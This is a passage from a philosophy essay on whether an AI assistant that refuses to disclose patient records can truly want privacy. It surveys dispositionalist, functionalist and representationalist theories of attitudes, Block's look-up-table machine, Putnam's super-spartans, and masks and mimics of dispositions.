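Step 1 means that the dispositions in the profile *constitute* wanting, as Schwitzgebel insists, and not just that they accompany it. Someone who thinks only that the two always occur together can still find the contrast meaningful, even if nothing ever fits it.

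Schwitzgebel allows some exceptions to step 1. He says having an attitude is *primarily* a matter of matching a profile, because some attitudes seem to need something more. Perhaps a woman cannot have marital love for Benjy if he is dead, even if she has not heard and has every tendency she had yesterday. Schwitzgebel suggests that her dispositions may have changed after all, since she can no longer be disposed to make plans *with* Benjy, only to try to. Philosophers also discuss Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a different chemical looks and tastes like water. A thirsty person there would apparently have our dispositions but want that chemical instead of water. Paterson, in *Doxastic Dispositions*, mentions such cases as one reason philosophers have commonly supposed that dispositions alone cannot determine what someone believes.

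These exceptions do not help the nurse much. The widow and the woman on Twin Earth obviously favour something, and the only doubt is about how to describe it, whereas the nurse doubts that the phrase-matcher favours anything.

### Does the whole profile come down to behaviour?

Wide dispositionalists reject step 2, because they include dispositions to have conscious experiences in the profile and do not think behaviour can define these. Schwitzgebel imagines someone who believes plaid dungarees are hideous, refuses to wear them and thinks less of friends who do. He then supposes that when she sees a pair, she secretly feels delight, or only hears a trumpet in her head. Schwitzgebel expects most people would then hesitate to say that she finds dungarees hideous. He thinks people would disagree about a being that behaved the same way but had no experiences. On this kind of theory, the sentence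 ruled out in step 4 makes sense and could be true.

But the argument is easy to repair by replacing "behavioural" with "behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive" throughout. A wide dispositionalist then has to accept step 2, and the conclusion becomes that nothing can have all of *these* dispositions and lack the attitude. The nurse would avoid contradiction only if she meant that the assistant lacks some of the right experiences or thoughts.

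Narrow dispositionalists accept step 2 as it stands, and can deal with the interdependence of belief and desire by the technique that Lewis adapted from Ramsey. Philosophers generally thought that only functionalists could use it, because its variables stand for inner states that cause one another, and behaviourists did not want to mention such states. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists can use it too if they let the variables stand for causal bases. The causal basis of a disposition is the inner structure in virtue of which a thing has it, such as the molecular structure that makes a glass fragile. Schlosser's example is pain:

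*S is in pain if and only if there are internal states x₁, x₂ and x₃ such that bodily damage tends to cause x₁, x₁ tends to cause wincing and moaning, x₁ tends to cause x₂ and x₃, and S is in x₁.*

Here x₂ and x₃ replace the desire to relieve the pain and a belief about how to do so. Causal bases can also interfere with each other. A man who tends to fall asleep when tired may lie awake because he has drunk too much coffee, though he still has the tendency. A dispositionalist can similarly say that a person who wants both to stay and to leave has a causal basis for each desire, and that each basis interferes with the effects of the other.

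Schlosser's solution makes step 2 more plausible but changes step 3. Having the attitude now requires inner states that interact in certain ways, and a system might behave correctly without them. A narrow dispositionalist could reply that the variables are only placeholders in a pattern, as Schwitzgebel says of his own, but then it is less clear what it means for one variable to cause another. Schlosser thinks that even with this repair, behaviourism still differs from functionalism, mainly in that it posits no inner representations, which he argues is a mistake.

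### Having some of the dispositions and having enough

Step 4 does not follow from steps 1 to 3. A forest consists entirely of trees, but three trees beside a car park are not a forest, and a visitor who says "those are only trees, not a forest" has not contradicted herself. Similarly, the phrase-matcher refuses when a stranger asks outright for a patient record, as we would expect of anyone who wants records kept private, but it has hardly any of the other tendencies we would expect of such a person. So the nurse can truly say that it has only behavioural dispositions, even if wanting privacy consists entirely of such dispositions.

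The argument seemed to work because "the behavioural dispositions" is ambiguous. It can mean the dispositions the assistant has shown so far, or all those in the profile. Given steps 1 to 3, it is contradictory to say that something has the whole profile and lacks the attitude. But people who say that a machine "only behaves as if" it wanted something usually mean the behaviour they have seen.

Krzysztof Posłajko, who doubts that beliefs form a natural kind, relies on the same point. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, he asks how philosophers who look only at dispositions could ever say that a system merely seems to have beliefs, and suggests that they consider how rich its dispositional profile is. He imagines a robot that is roughly a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner. It answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses its information to pursue aims that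 someone else has set. He thinks we could doubt that it has beliefs, because none of its dispositions would justify ascribing to it plans or motives of its own. On his reading, Schwitzgebel might accept such a robot as a believer if its answers were consistent enough.

We can therefore ask two questions about an assistant. The partial-profile question is whether it has enough of the dispositions characteristic of an attitude to have that attitude. The full-profile question is whether something with *all* of them could still lack the attitude. The partial-profile question makes sense on every theory, because on every theory a system can have too few of the dispositions. It is also largely empirical, since the hospital can reword the request, change the raters or leave a record open on a screen, and see what each assistant does.

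It is only partly empirical, because we also have to decide how much is enough. Posłajko and Schwitzgebel could agree about everything the robot would do and still disagree about whether it believes anything. Some cases, such as Alfred's gratitude, may also have no yes-or-no answer. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* takes this view of people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but are disposed to act as if they were not. He later argued, in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2021), that we should require people to "walk the walk" before we credit them fully with a belief, because this directs our attention to what matters most. If he is right, how much is enough depends partly on what we want to use the word "belief" for.

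### What changes if we start from functionalism

A functionalist would replace step 1 with the claim that to have a pro-attitude is to be in an inner state that fills a certain causal role. Wanting privacy, for example, is just being in a state with the right causes and effects. It does not follow that wanting privacy is just having certain behavioural dispositions, since a system might have all of those without any inner state that fills the role. A functionalist can therefore consistently say that something has the dispositions but lacks the attitude, though not that something is in a state that fills the entire role and still does not want privacy.

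Representationalists require more, holding that someone believes or wants something only if an inner state has the right content and plays the right role in the system. The table compares the theories.

| Theory | "It has all the behavioural dispositions but not the attitude" | "It has the whole profile but not the attitude" |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Contradictory | Contradictory |
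| Wide dispositionalism | Coherent | Contradictory |
| Functionalism | Coherent | Contradictory if the profile includes the whole causal role |
| Representationalism | Coherent | Coherent |

### Schwitzgebel's case that nothing beyond the profile counts

Schwitzgebel calls his position superficialism. A superficialist about some property thinks that readily observable "surface" facts settle whether a thing has it. Superficialists can differ over which facts count as surface facts. One superficialist about cats might accept a convincing robot cat, while another might require the right internal organs but not cat DNA. For attitudes, Schwitzgebel counts what someone would do, think and consciously feel, but not brain states or low-level architecture. Behaviourists are superficialists who count only behaviour, so they would have to say that a solid block of balsa wood finds dungarees hideous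 if it somehow always acted like a person who does.

Schwitzgebel appeals first to our intuitions about cases, one of which is about valuing. Aliens from Beta Hydri readily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They list molybdenum at a higher price and, once they have learnt English, say that it is more valuable. When a trade succeeds, they feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders, and they daydream about being praised for coming home loaded with molybdenum. We know nothing about their biology or cognitive architecture, but Schwitzgebel says that ordinary people would find it entirely natural to say that the aliens value molybdenum over gold. In another case, a woman called Andi has in her brain whatever inner structure a rival theory takes to be sufficient for believing that giraffes are born six feet tall. But she would guess that newborn giraffes are three feet tall at most,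 and she would be astonished if a zookeeper told her the real height. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be odd to say that Andi had the belief all along.

Schwitzgebel's pragmatic defence starts from why we care what people believe. We want to know what they would do, feel and conclude, and we care about their inner architecture only so far as it supports these things. Suppose we invented the word "schmelieve" for people whose dispositions match ours but whose inner architecture differs greatly. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. Someone choosing a birthday present for either of them would need to know the same thing, so we would soon want a third word for what they share, such as Schwitzgebel's "lululieve". We would also use it for people we had just met, because we would not know which architecture they had. He thinks this word would be more useful for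 most purposes, and that it is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

Critics such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a scientific theory of belief has to look at the underlying architecture. Schwitzgebel replies that this would give us a theory of human or mammalian belief, when we want one that could also apply to aliens and machines. Personality psychologists study extraversion scientifically without identifying it with a brain structure. He also thinks the most obvious way of treating beliefs as stored inner items leads to pointless puzzles, such as how many beliefs a person has. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he complains that representationalists take a "cartoon sketch of the mind" too literally.

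### What an opponent should say

An opponent can accept Schwitzgebel's description of the aliens and still reject his conclusion. The aliens plan ways to get molybdenum, picture themselves with it and judge one another's trades. It is hard to see how they could do this without something inside them that keeps track of molybdenum, and if they have that, a functionalist or a representationalist would also say that they value it. So the case shows that valuing does not require a *human* architecture, but it does not show that architecture is irrelevant. Andi's case shows that a certain inner state is not sufficient for a belief, but that state might still be necessary.

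The intuitions may also show only how we *recognise* attitudes. Posłajko agrees that people apply the word "belief" by superficial criteria. But he thinks that once they have decided from someone's conduct that she believes something, they tend to infer that an inner state causes the conduct. The marks by which we recognise something need not settle what it is, as fool's gold shows. Schwitzgebel partly agrees, since he suspects that the ordinary concept of belief has conflicting strands, some superficial and some not.

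"Schmelief" shows that we would want a word for what Trina and Jordan share, but we could still want another word for what they do not share. Doctors find "fever" useful for patients with many different infections, and they also need the names of the infections. The opponent cannot show that the inner difference matters in a full-profile case by saying that Jordan might behave differently from Trina under some unusual pressure. If he would, his dispositions differ from hers, and we are back to the partial-profile question. In a full-profile case there is no difference in behaviour left to predict, so the opponent has to say that we also care about what explains the behaviour.

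Schwitzgebel replies, much as Ryle did, that "because" can cite a disposition, such as fragility, without naming an inner cause. Posłajko finds it simpler to suppose that "because" is causal in psychological explanations, as it usually is elsewhere, but he admits that neither side has a quick argument. The comparison with fragility is partly fair, since "It was fragile" does explain something. It rules out that the glass was tough and somebody used a sledgehammer. But we can also ask what made the glass fragile, and it seems reasonable to ask what makes a clerk reliably protect records.

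Schwitzgebel's surface also includes much that nobody can observe. The president's sycophant may hide her contempt all her life, and Schwitzgebel would still count it as part of the surface, because we care about what people inwardly feel. If caring about something is enough to include it, an opponent who cares about causes can ask why causes should be left out.

An older remark by Schwitzgebel is probably the most useful to an opponent. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he says that scientists might one day find the structure that a person has if she believes that her daughter is at school, and that he would abandon dispositionalism if they did. But if having the whole profile without the belief were a contradiction, no discovery about the brain could show that it happens. His remark suggests that the contrast is coherent and that he regards the deeper structure as unproven.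 His phrase "or should have meant" also reads more like a proposal about how to use the word than an analysis of what it already means.

The three defences give good reasons for using attitude words to describe dispositions, and they make it harder to justify requiring more. Posłajko thinks there is little evidence so far for deep inner states that correspond to the beliefs we ascribe. But the defences do not show that the full-profile question is meaningless. At most, they support the more cautious conclusion that the contrast makes sense but never marks a difference worth caring about.

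### Can dispositionalism dissolve the moral problem?

Suikkanen (2024), in *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem*, uses a similar strategy on a dispute about whether a moral judgement is a belief, a pro-attitude or both. Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) presents the dispute as a conflict between three claims, each of them plausible:

- A moral judgement expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
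- Someone who judges that it is right to do something is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
- Being motivated requires a desire as well as a belief, and no belief is necessarily connected to a desire.

Expressivists reject the claim about belief, externalists reject the claim about motivation, and anti-Humeans reject the separation of belief from desire. Smith tried to keep all three claims. He proposed that to judge an act right is to believe that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. Someone who believes this but has no desire to do the act is incoherent, so a rational person will form the desire.

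Suikkanen objects that Smith never explains what this incoherence is. Two beliefs conflict if they cannot both be true, and two desires conflict if we cannot satisfy both. But suppose a man believes that fully rational people would want him to return a wallet. His belief can be true whether he returns the wallet or keeps it, so by these standards it conflicts with neither a desire to return it nor a desire to keep it.

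Suikkanen then assumes dispositionalism for the sake of argument. In his example, Sarah believes that eating meat is wrong. She has theoretical dispositions, such as to argue with people who deny it and to use it as a premise in her reasoning, and practical ones, such as to order vegetarian food and to feel awkward among people eating meat. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has the theoretical dispositions of someone who believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is wrong, but not the practical ones. He concludes that it is wrong and resolves to turn Jim in, but cannot do it when he gets the chance. If only theoretical dispositions make up a moral belief, Huck believes that helping Jim is wrong. If only practical ones do, he believes that it is not wrong, and if a belief requires both kinds, he believes neither. Suikkanen matches these answers to externalism, expressivism and the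 view that moral judgements are beliefs that necessarily motivate. He expects philosophers to go on disagreeing about them as they did about Smith's three claims.

To avoid this problem, he divides the two groups into thousands of narrower dispositions, which a person can have in any combination. Someone with most of them has the belief, someone with few lacks it, and for a wide range of cases in between there is no fact of the matter. Huck probably falls in this range, along with the amoralists and psychopaths whom philosophers discuss, so these cases cannot decide between externalism and expressivism. Suikkanen adds that the individual dispositions are neither beliefs nor desires, so there is no answer to the question of which kind of state a moral judgement fundamentally is. He thinks functionalists, representationalists and interpretationists can make the same moves, since their theories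 also allow for in-between cases.

This seems partly right, since if Sarah's judgement is not a single inner state, we need not ask which kind of state it is. But much of the dispute returns, because whether Huck has most of the relevant dispositions or only half depends on how we count and weight them. His tendency to protect Jim could count as one disposition, or as a hundred if we imagine a hundred chances to betray him. If theoretical dispositions matter more than practical ones, Huck does believe that helping Jim is wrong, as an externalist would say. Placing him in the middle assumes that the two kinds matter about equally, which is what the two sides disagree about.

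No single disposition is a belief or a desire, but it does not follow that the whole pattern is neither. Smith's account of direction of fit can apply to a whole pattern of dispositions. Suikkanen also holds that someone could have the theoretical dispositions without the practical ones. If so, we can ask why the two usually occur together and whether someone with only the theoretical ones is irrational. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) returns to a related question. He says that his earlier book gave the wrong answer about whether intrinsic desires are open to reasoned criticism, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

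Suppose an argument convinces Sarah that eating meat is harmless, and she stops saying that it is wrong. Her discomfort at the butcher's and her habit of ordering lentils may fade too, in which case the whole pattern has responded to evidence as we expect a belief to. Or they may persist and continue to guide what she buys, as we would expect of a desire. We could find out which by observing her. These questions are narrower than Smith's original question, but they are still about whether a moral judgement includes a pro-attitude.

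## Same behaviour, different inner causes

Two assistants that work differently usually behave differently sooner or later, as the phrase-matcher and the privacy-guard do when a caller avoids the listed phrases. Real systems are therefore a poor test of the full-profile question, so philosophers have invented cases in which two beings would behave alike in every circumstance and differ only in what produces the behaviour.

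### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block described the best-known case, a machine that converses perfectly without thinking, in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He was arguing against a view suggested by Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first made the view as strong as he could. Judges are easy to fool, so he replaced the judge's opinion with a requirement that the replies actually be sensible. He also required only the capacity to reply, because paralysed people can think but are not disposed to reply. On the improved view, being intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason, means having the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

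This view survives objections that defeat other behaviourist theories. A man can pretend to be in pain because he has other mental states, such as a wish for sympathy. It is much harder to see how something with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to have it. Block's machine does so as follows:

1. Consider every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is finite too.
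2. Programmers go through the strings and keep those that read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing, they imagine a particular speaker, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. They record these strings on a tape.
4. When a tester types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. If the tester answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

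The tape would have to be enormous. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He assumes, arbitrarily as he says, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about 100. The number of strings is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Each further sentence multiplies the total by 10¹⁵. Block also describes a more economical version, in which the programmers write just one reply to each possible remark and arrange the conversations as a branching tree. Only the tester's 50 sentences then multiply the branches, but by the same figures there are still 10⁷⁵⁰ of them.

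Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it for that point in the conversation. He concludes that no behavioural capacity is sufficient for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He calls the second claim psychologism.

Block was writing about thought, but he adds that his machine has no mental states at all, so presumably it wants nothing. He also thinks that engineers could in principle build a robot on the same plan, because an intelligent being's senses need only pass on a finite number of different signals in a given time. We can therefore imagine a look-up copy of the privacy-guard. Its programmers have recorded what the privacy-guard would do in every course that an hour at the hospital could take. The copy refuses strangers, answers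 patients and closes the file on the waiting-room screen, each time by finding the next entry. Narrow dispositionalists apparently have to say that it values privacy as much as the original.

Block allows that thinking beings may work differently from humans. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, but whose minds work very differently. They might translate each sentence into an artificial logical language before drawing inferences from it, while we reason in English. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent-looking behaviour rules out intelligence.

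Block supports this with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own against both by playing each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns how he does it will stop thinking him a genius. The machine similarly relies on its programmers' intelligence, but Block would still call it unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced its tape without them, because its processing would be just as elementary.

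### Replies to Block

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block replies that a merely possible counterexample is enough, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. That seems right, but the objection still matters when we judge real systems. If an assistant responds sensibly to an open-ended range of requests and surprises, we can be sure it is not looking up its replies in a table of whole conversations. Its behaviour is then good evidence about its inner workings, even if the two are not the same thing.

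Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of the paper, proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids the exponential explosion. Block replies that this adds a condition on inner processing and so concedes his point. He also finds the condition unclear. If the method only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might satisfy it, and if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human brains might fail. Finally, he describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body to work out what she would type. This needs no explosive search, but Block thinks the computer would be doing physics and not philosophy. He admits that he hasn't fully argued for this. It is less convincing than his verdict on the tape, because the calculation would at least track every process in her brain.

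Another reply is that a finite table lacks some of the clerk's dispositions. The look-up copy runs out of entries at the end of the hour, whereas the clerk would go on refusing strangers. Block points out that people stop too, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. His critic can say that people *would* go on if death, boredom and forgetting did not interfere. Block grants this, but says that spelling it out requires distinguishing mechanisms for language, memory and motivation, which a behaviourist cannot do.

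This answer works against behaviourists, but dispositionalists who are willing to mention inner states can reply that the copy lacks a disposition the clerk has. In Block's better answer, programmers who never hear the questions keep adding to the machine's tape faster than the conversation uses it up. This machine never runs out of replies, but Block thinks it is no more intelligent than the first.

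*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour, not in its processes. One might support this by noting that the machine would not know this morning's news. Block answers that an intelligent castaway would not know it either. The castaway could learn it from the questioner, but so, in effect, could the machine, because the tape includes conversations in which the questioner reports the news. A defender of the paper's claim would need to find something the machine says wrongly or cannot say, and Block's instructions to the programmers leave little room for that.

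A superficialist, who thinks that surface facts settle what attitudes a thing has, can accept the result. Schwitzgebel's figure of balsa wood is an even more extreme case than Block's machine, because the wood is uniform and contains nothing that could process information. He presumes such a figure is physically impossible, but behaviourists must still count it as a believer if it acts in every way like one. Schwitzgebel would also want to know whether the wood, or Block's machine, had the right experiences. If it did, he would not care how it worked.

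The wooden figure is hard to judge because we cannot imagine how it acts. With Block's machine, we know where every reply comes from, which makes the toaster comparison so persuasive. But if scientists found that human brains had been looking up their responses all along, we would be astonished, but we would probably not conclude that nobody had ever wanted anything. Block admits that he is not sure what he would then say about human intelligence, and that he might have to call his machine intelligent. He thinks the supposition is absurd as a claim about humans, which is fair, but it still suggests that his verdict depends partly on a contrast with how we actually work.

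### Putnam's Super-Spartans

Block describes behaviour without a mind behind it, whereas Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, describes pain without the usual behaviour. He imagines a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but for ideological reasons have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. They mention their pain only in pleasant, level voices. After millions of years, their children are born with the same convictions. Putnam then imagines "super-super-spartans", who don't talk about their pain at all and pretend not to know what pain is. One of them may still think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that this would disgrace his family.

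Putnam was arguing against logical behaviourism, which originally held that all talk about minds can be translated into talk about actual and possible behaviour. A logical behaviourist might object that we could not distinguish the super-super-spartans from people who really had no pain. Putnam replies that we could examine their brains. If we had learnt to decode people's unspoken thoughts from their brain waves, and the same method turned the super-super-spartans' brain waves into complaints in good English, pain would be the only reasonable explanation.

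The super-spartan case is about pain, but it also involves attitudes. The super-spartans dislike their pain, and Putnam says they may have desires to cry out that they always suppress, which are real desires that never lead to action. Wide dispositionalists can account for the super-spartans, since they are disposed to feel and think as people in pain do. Schwitzgebel adds that we readily ascribe a belief to someone who has the right experiences if there is an excuse for the missing behaviour, such as paralysis, and the super-spartans have a strong excuse. If someone without an excuse feels passionately sure of something but has no inclination to say it or act on it, he expects us to have no clear intuition about whether they believe it.

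Narrow dispositionalists can say that each super-spartan *would* scream if he stopped caring about disgrace. Putnam describes one who comes to think as we do and begins to show pain normally. He uses this convert against behaviourists who insist that at least some members of a species must show pain if any of them feel it, since it would be absurd for everyone else's pain to depend on one man's conversion. But a disposition need never show itself. The others would scream if they changed their minds, whether or not any of them does.

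This reply risks making the theory trivial. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan reports that Galen Strawson separates desires from dispositions to act in public. Milligan notes that if we describe the triggering conditions broadly enough, anyone with a desire must have such a disposition, because all else being equal they would bring about what they want if they could. A dispositionalist who defends the theory this way no longer claims anything that Strawson needs to deny.

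### Roles and the states that fill them

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the causal basis of a glass vase's fragility is its irregular atomic structure. A biscuit is also fragile, but its fragility has a different basis. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition could be "bare", with no causal basis. Schwitzgebel's wooden figure comes close to having bare dispositions, since nothing in the wood seems able to explain the figure's behaviour.

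Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, but they disagree about whether the state is the role or whatever fills it. Similarly, "the nurse in charge" of a ward can mean the position, which is the same every night, or Ms Reyes, who fills it tonight. Role functionalists say that wanting tea is having some inner state that plays the tea-wanting role. Realiser functionalists say that it is the particular state that plays the role, which in humans is presumably a brain state. If a clerk and the privacy-guard both want a record kept private, role functionalists will say that they share a mental state. Realiser functionalists will say that they are in different states, which we call by the same name because each does the same job in its owner.

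The look-up copy has inner states too, since it must keep track of its place in the tree. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that the simplest functionalist theories identify mental states with machine states defined by a table of instructions. But the copy's place in the tree just sums up everything that has happened so far. No part of it persists across conversations and combines with a separate state of taking the caller for a stranger. So functionalists of both kinds can agree with Block that the copy does not value privacy. They can't then say, as Block reports some of them did, that inner differences never matter if they have no effect on actual or possible behaviour.

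### What does a want explain?

A man puts the kettle on, and his wife says he did it because he wants tea. If wanting tea is just being disposed to do what will get him tea, she seems to have said only that he did it because he tends to do such things. Molière mocked a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep.

Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982), make three claims that sharpen the objection:

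- Every disposition has a causal basis.
- The disposition is distinct from its basis.
- The disposition is not causally active.

When a vase breaks, the blow and the vase's atomic structure are enough to cause the break. Other fragile things have different structures, so fragility is apparently not the same thing as this structure. But then the fragility does not help cause the break. If wants are dispositions, the same reasoning implies that they cause nothing, which contradicts Davidson's claim that a want explains an act only by helping to cause it.

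One reply starts from the first of the three claims, that every disposition has a basis. If that is true, the wife has told us that something in her husband caused him to put the kettle on, and that it is the kind of thing that would also have led him to accept a cup from her or look for a café. She has therefore told us a good deal about the cause without identifying it.

Realiser functionalists deny the second claim and identify the want with its basis, so that the want itself causes the act. Some philosophers argue in the same way about dispositions in general. They say that elasticity and having polymer chains must be one property, because both make exactly the same causal contribution to an elastic band. But elastic things need not all contain polymer chains, just as people and hospital programs need not have the same inner states. The usual answer is that "elasticity" refers to different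 properties in different materials, which makes it harder to say what all elastic things share.

The wife's remark is also less circular than it looked, because wanting tea is not a disposition to put kettles on. Wanting tea leads the man to put the kettle on only if he believes this will help him get tea. So her explanation rules out his filling a hot-water bottle, and we can predict from it that he will turn the kettle off if he finds there is no tea in the house. The doctor's remark about opium did not support any comparable prediction.

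These replies save everyday explanations, but they don't fully answer Putnam. He compares pain to a disease such as polio. When scientists discovered the virus that causes polio, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had not had polio. Putnam argues that the word had not changed its meaning, because even before the discovery doctors could say correctly that a virus caused polio. In his view, "polio" had always meant whatever normally produced those symptoms. If "wanting" works the same way, it refers to the normal cause of a certain pattern of behaviour, and something could show the whole pattern without wanting anything.

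This gives the nurse's remark a clear meaning even if the system she is describing has every behavioural disposition of someone who values privacy. Whether the remark would ever be true depends on what science finds. Polio turned out to have a single kind of cause. But if human wants have several kinds of cause, as Putnam's account allows for multiple sclerosis, an unfamiliar cause is not by itself a reason to deny that a system has wants.

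### Masks and mimics

Dispositionalists can distinguish real attitudes from apparent ones without following Putnam, because what a thing does can differ from what it is disposed to do. A mask blocks a disposition without removing it. A dog in a muzzle bites nobody, but it may still be disposed to bite. In a mimic, the behaviour occurs without the disposition. A dog on a short lead may come whenever its owner calls, but only because he tugs the lead as he calls, and it may not be obedient at all. We can find out what each dog is disposed to do by taking off the muzzle or the lead.

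The filter that replaced a careless program's answers with refusals was a mimic. An administrator's override that forced the privacy-guard to release a file would mask the privacy-guard's disposition to protect it. Philosophers also discuss "finks", which remove a disposition just as it is about to show. Lewis imagined a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and would change its structure if anyone struck it. Similarly, a hospital program might be ready to disclose any record but download stricter instructions the moment a stranger asked for one.

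Jones's chess is a mimic too, since he would stop playing well if one of the grandmasters went home. The speech of a two-way radio is also a mimic, because its answers are sensible only as long as the person at the other end is. Block says that his machine, unlike the radio, has its own capacity to answer. Nobody helps the machine while it runs, so there is nobody to disconnect it from. A dispositionalist could still call it a mimic because looking up an answer is not the standard process by which people reply. But that would judge the machine by its inner causes, as Block does.

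The muzzle and the lead are outside the dog, and many philosophers think that masks and finks must always be outside the thing that has the disposition. If something in the glass itself would stop it from breaking, they say, the glass isn't fragile. Ashwell (2010) argues against this view in *Superficial Dispositionalism*. A sour fruit might also contain a protein that makes sour things taste sweet. Anyone who bites into it tastes something sweet, so on the view Ashwell rejects, the fruit is not disposed to taste sour. But if someone stood by with a spray that would stop the protein from affecting the eater's taste buds, anyone who bit into the fruit would taste something sour, so the fruit would now seem to be disposed to taste sour. Yet the fruit would not have changed. If such dispositions depend only on what a thing is like in itself, we should say that the fruit was disposed to taste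 sour all along and that its own protein masked this.

Opponents suspect that Ashwell has confused the whole fruit with a part of it, and that only the part without the protein is disposed to taste sour. She answers that the fruit need not have any part free of the protein. The protein might even help to make the fruit sour, in which case removing it would also remove the sourness.

Inner masks help explain conflicting desires. In her thesis, Ashwell gives the example of someone who wants coffee for the taste but also wants to go without it so that she can sleep. If she goes without, we can say that her desire to sleep has masked her disposition to get coffee. The super-spartans' convictions mask their disposition to scream in the same way. More generally, Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine assumptions behind the main objections to dispositional theories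 of desire.

But inner masks also make it easy to credit things with dispositions that they never show. Someone could say that the phrase-matcher is disposed to protect every record, and that its short list of phrases masks this. We can answer that the phrase-matcher would refuse nobody if we deleted the list, whereas the woman would have her coffee if she did not need to sleep. Removing the supposed mask is a good test where we can do it, but it can't be a definition, because if Ashwell is right about the fruit, some inner masks can't be removed without destroying what they mask.

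### Which inner differences show up in the profile

A difference in inner cause shows up in an attitude's profile if the two causes would lead to different responses in some relevant circumstance. A list of phrases and a wish to please raters both differ from a goal in this way. Dependence on a helper, such as the filter or the second grandmaster, shows up when the helper is gone, and dependence on a table that covers an hour shows up when the hour is over. The super-super-spartans think and feel differently from people who feel no pain, and would also act differently from them if the spartans lost their convictions.

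Other differences do not show up in the profile, such as whether a system is made of neurons or silicon, whether it reasons in English or in a logical language, and whether it works out its responses or reads them from an endless tape. Some of these would affect dispositions outside the profile. Translation takes time, so the Martians might answer a little more slowly than we do. If a technician erased one line of the look-up copy's table, the copy would go wrong in one kind of conversation, while damage to one component of the privacy-guard might change all its replies. But neither answering quickly nor breaking down in a particular way is characteristic of wanting a record kept private.

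Someone who thinks the Martians have wants and the endless tape has none therefore cannot appeal to the profile of behaviour to distinguish them. They have to say what is missing from the way the tape works. Block says the tape lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he wishes he could say more about what this richness is.

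## Whether the tendency serves a goal

Most people who say that something has only a tendency have a simpler idea in mind than Block's richness of processing. They may mean that it keeps doing something but not in order to achieve anything, as when we call a man's nail-biting a mere habit. On this reading, a tendency amounts to a want only if it serves a goal, and we recognise a goal by the agent's readiness to try another means when one fails. A man who wants tea and finds the kettle broken will boil water in a saucepan. If he only has a habit of switching the kettle on when he gets home, he may do it even when he has run out of tea.

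### Doing whatever one believes will work

Anscombe thought that the primitive sign of wanting something is trying to get it. But people also want things that they are not trying to get. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango but is unwilling to go shopping for one. The action-based theory therefore appeals to what an agent is disposed to do, and the woman who stutters showed why its standard version also mentions belief:

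*An organism desires p if and only if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring p about.*

The word "whatever" is important because, if the woman wanted to stutter and a speech therapist cured her, she would look for another way to stutter.

The definition of desire should not require too much of a creature's beliefs. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, starts from Stalnaker's definition but allows perceptions and memories to take the place of beliefs, so a dog that smells its dinner can want it even if dogs have no beliefs. He also counts only states about where to find the desired thing or how to get it, so a dog that is wrong about who is at the door can still want its dinner.

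Pineda-Oliva also emphasises that a desire normally ends once the agent believes it is satisfied. Someone who wants to ask her boss for a rise stops wanting to when she thinks she has asked. The desire for a long and healthy life can last for decades because, he argues, a healthy forty-year-old's desire is being satisfied but is not satisfied yet. We can therefore also recognise a goal by whether the behaviour that serves it would stop when there is nothing left to achieve. The phrase-matcher fails this test, because it would go on refusing to disclose a file even if the hospital had shredded it and deleted every copy.

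Stampe's nervous tennis player is a harder case than the woman who stutters, because he is disposed to serve in just the way he believes will make him double fault. The belief-guided definition therefore seems to imply that he wants to double fault.

One answer is to insist on "whatever" again. The player could also double fault by stepping over the baseline twice or by hitting both balls into the crowd, and presumably he is not drawn to do either. But this may only be because he has not become anxious about doing those things. A sufficiently anxious player might find any way of losing the point hard to avoid as soon as he thought of it, and we still would not say that he wanted to lose it.

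### Functions and learning

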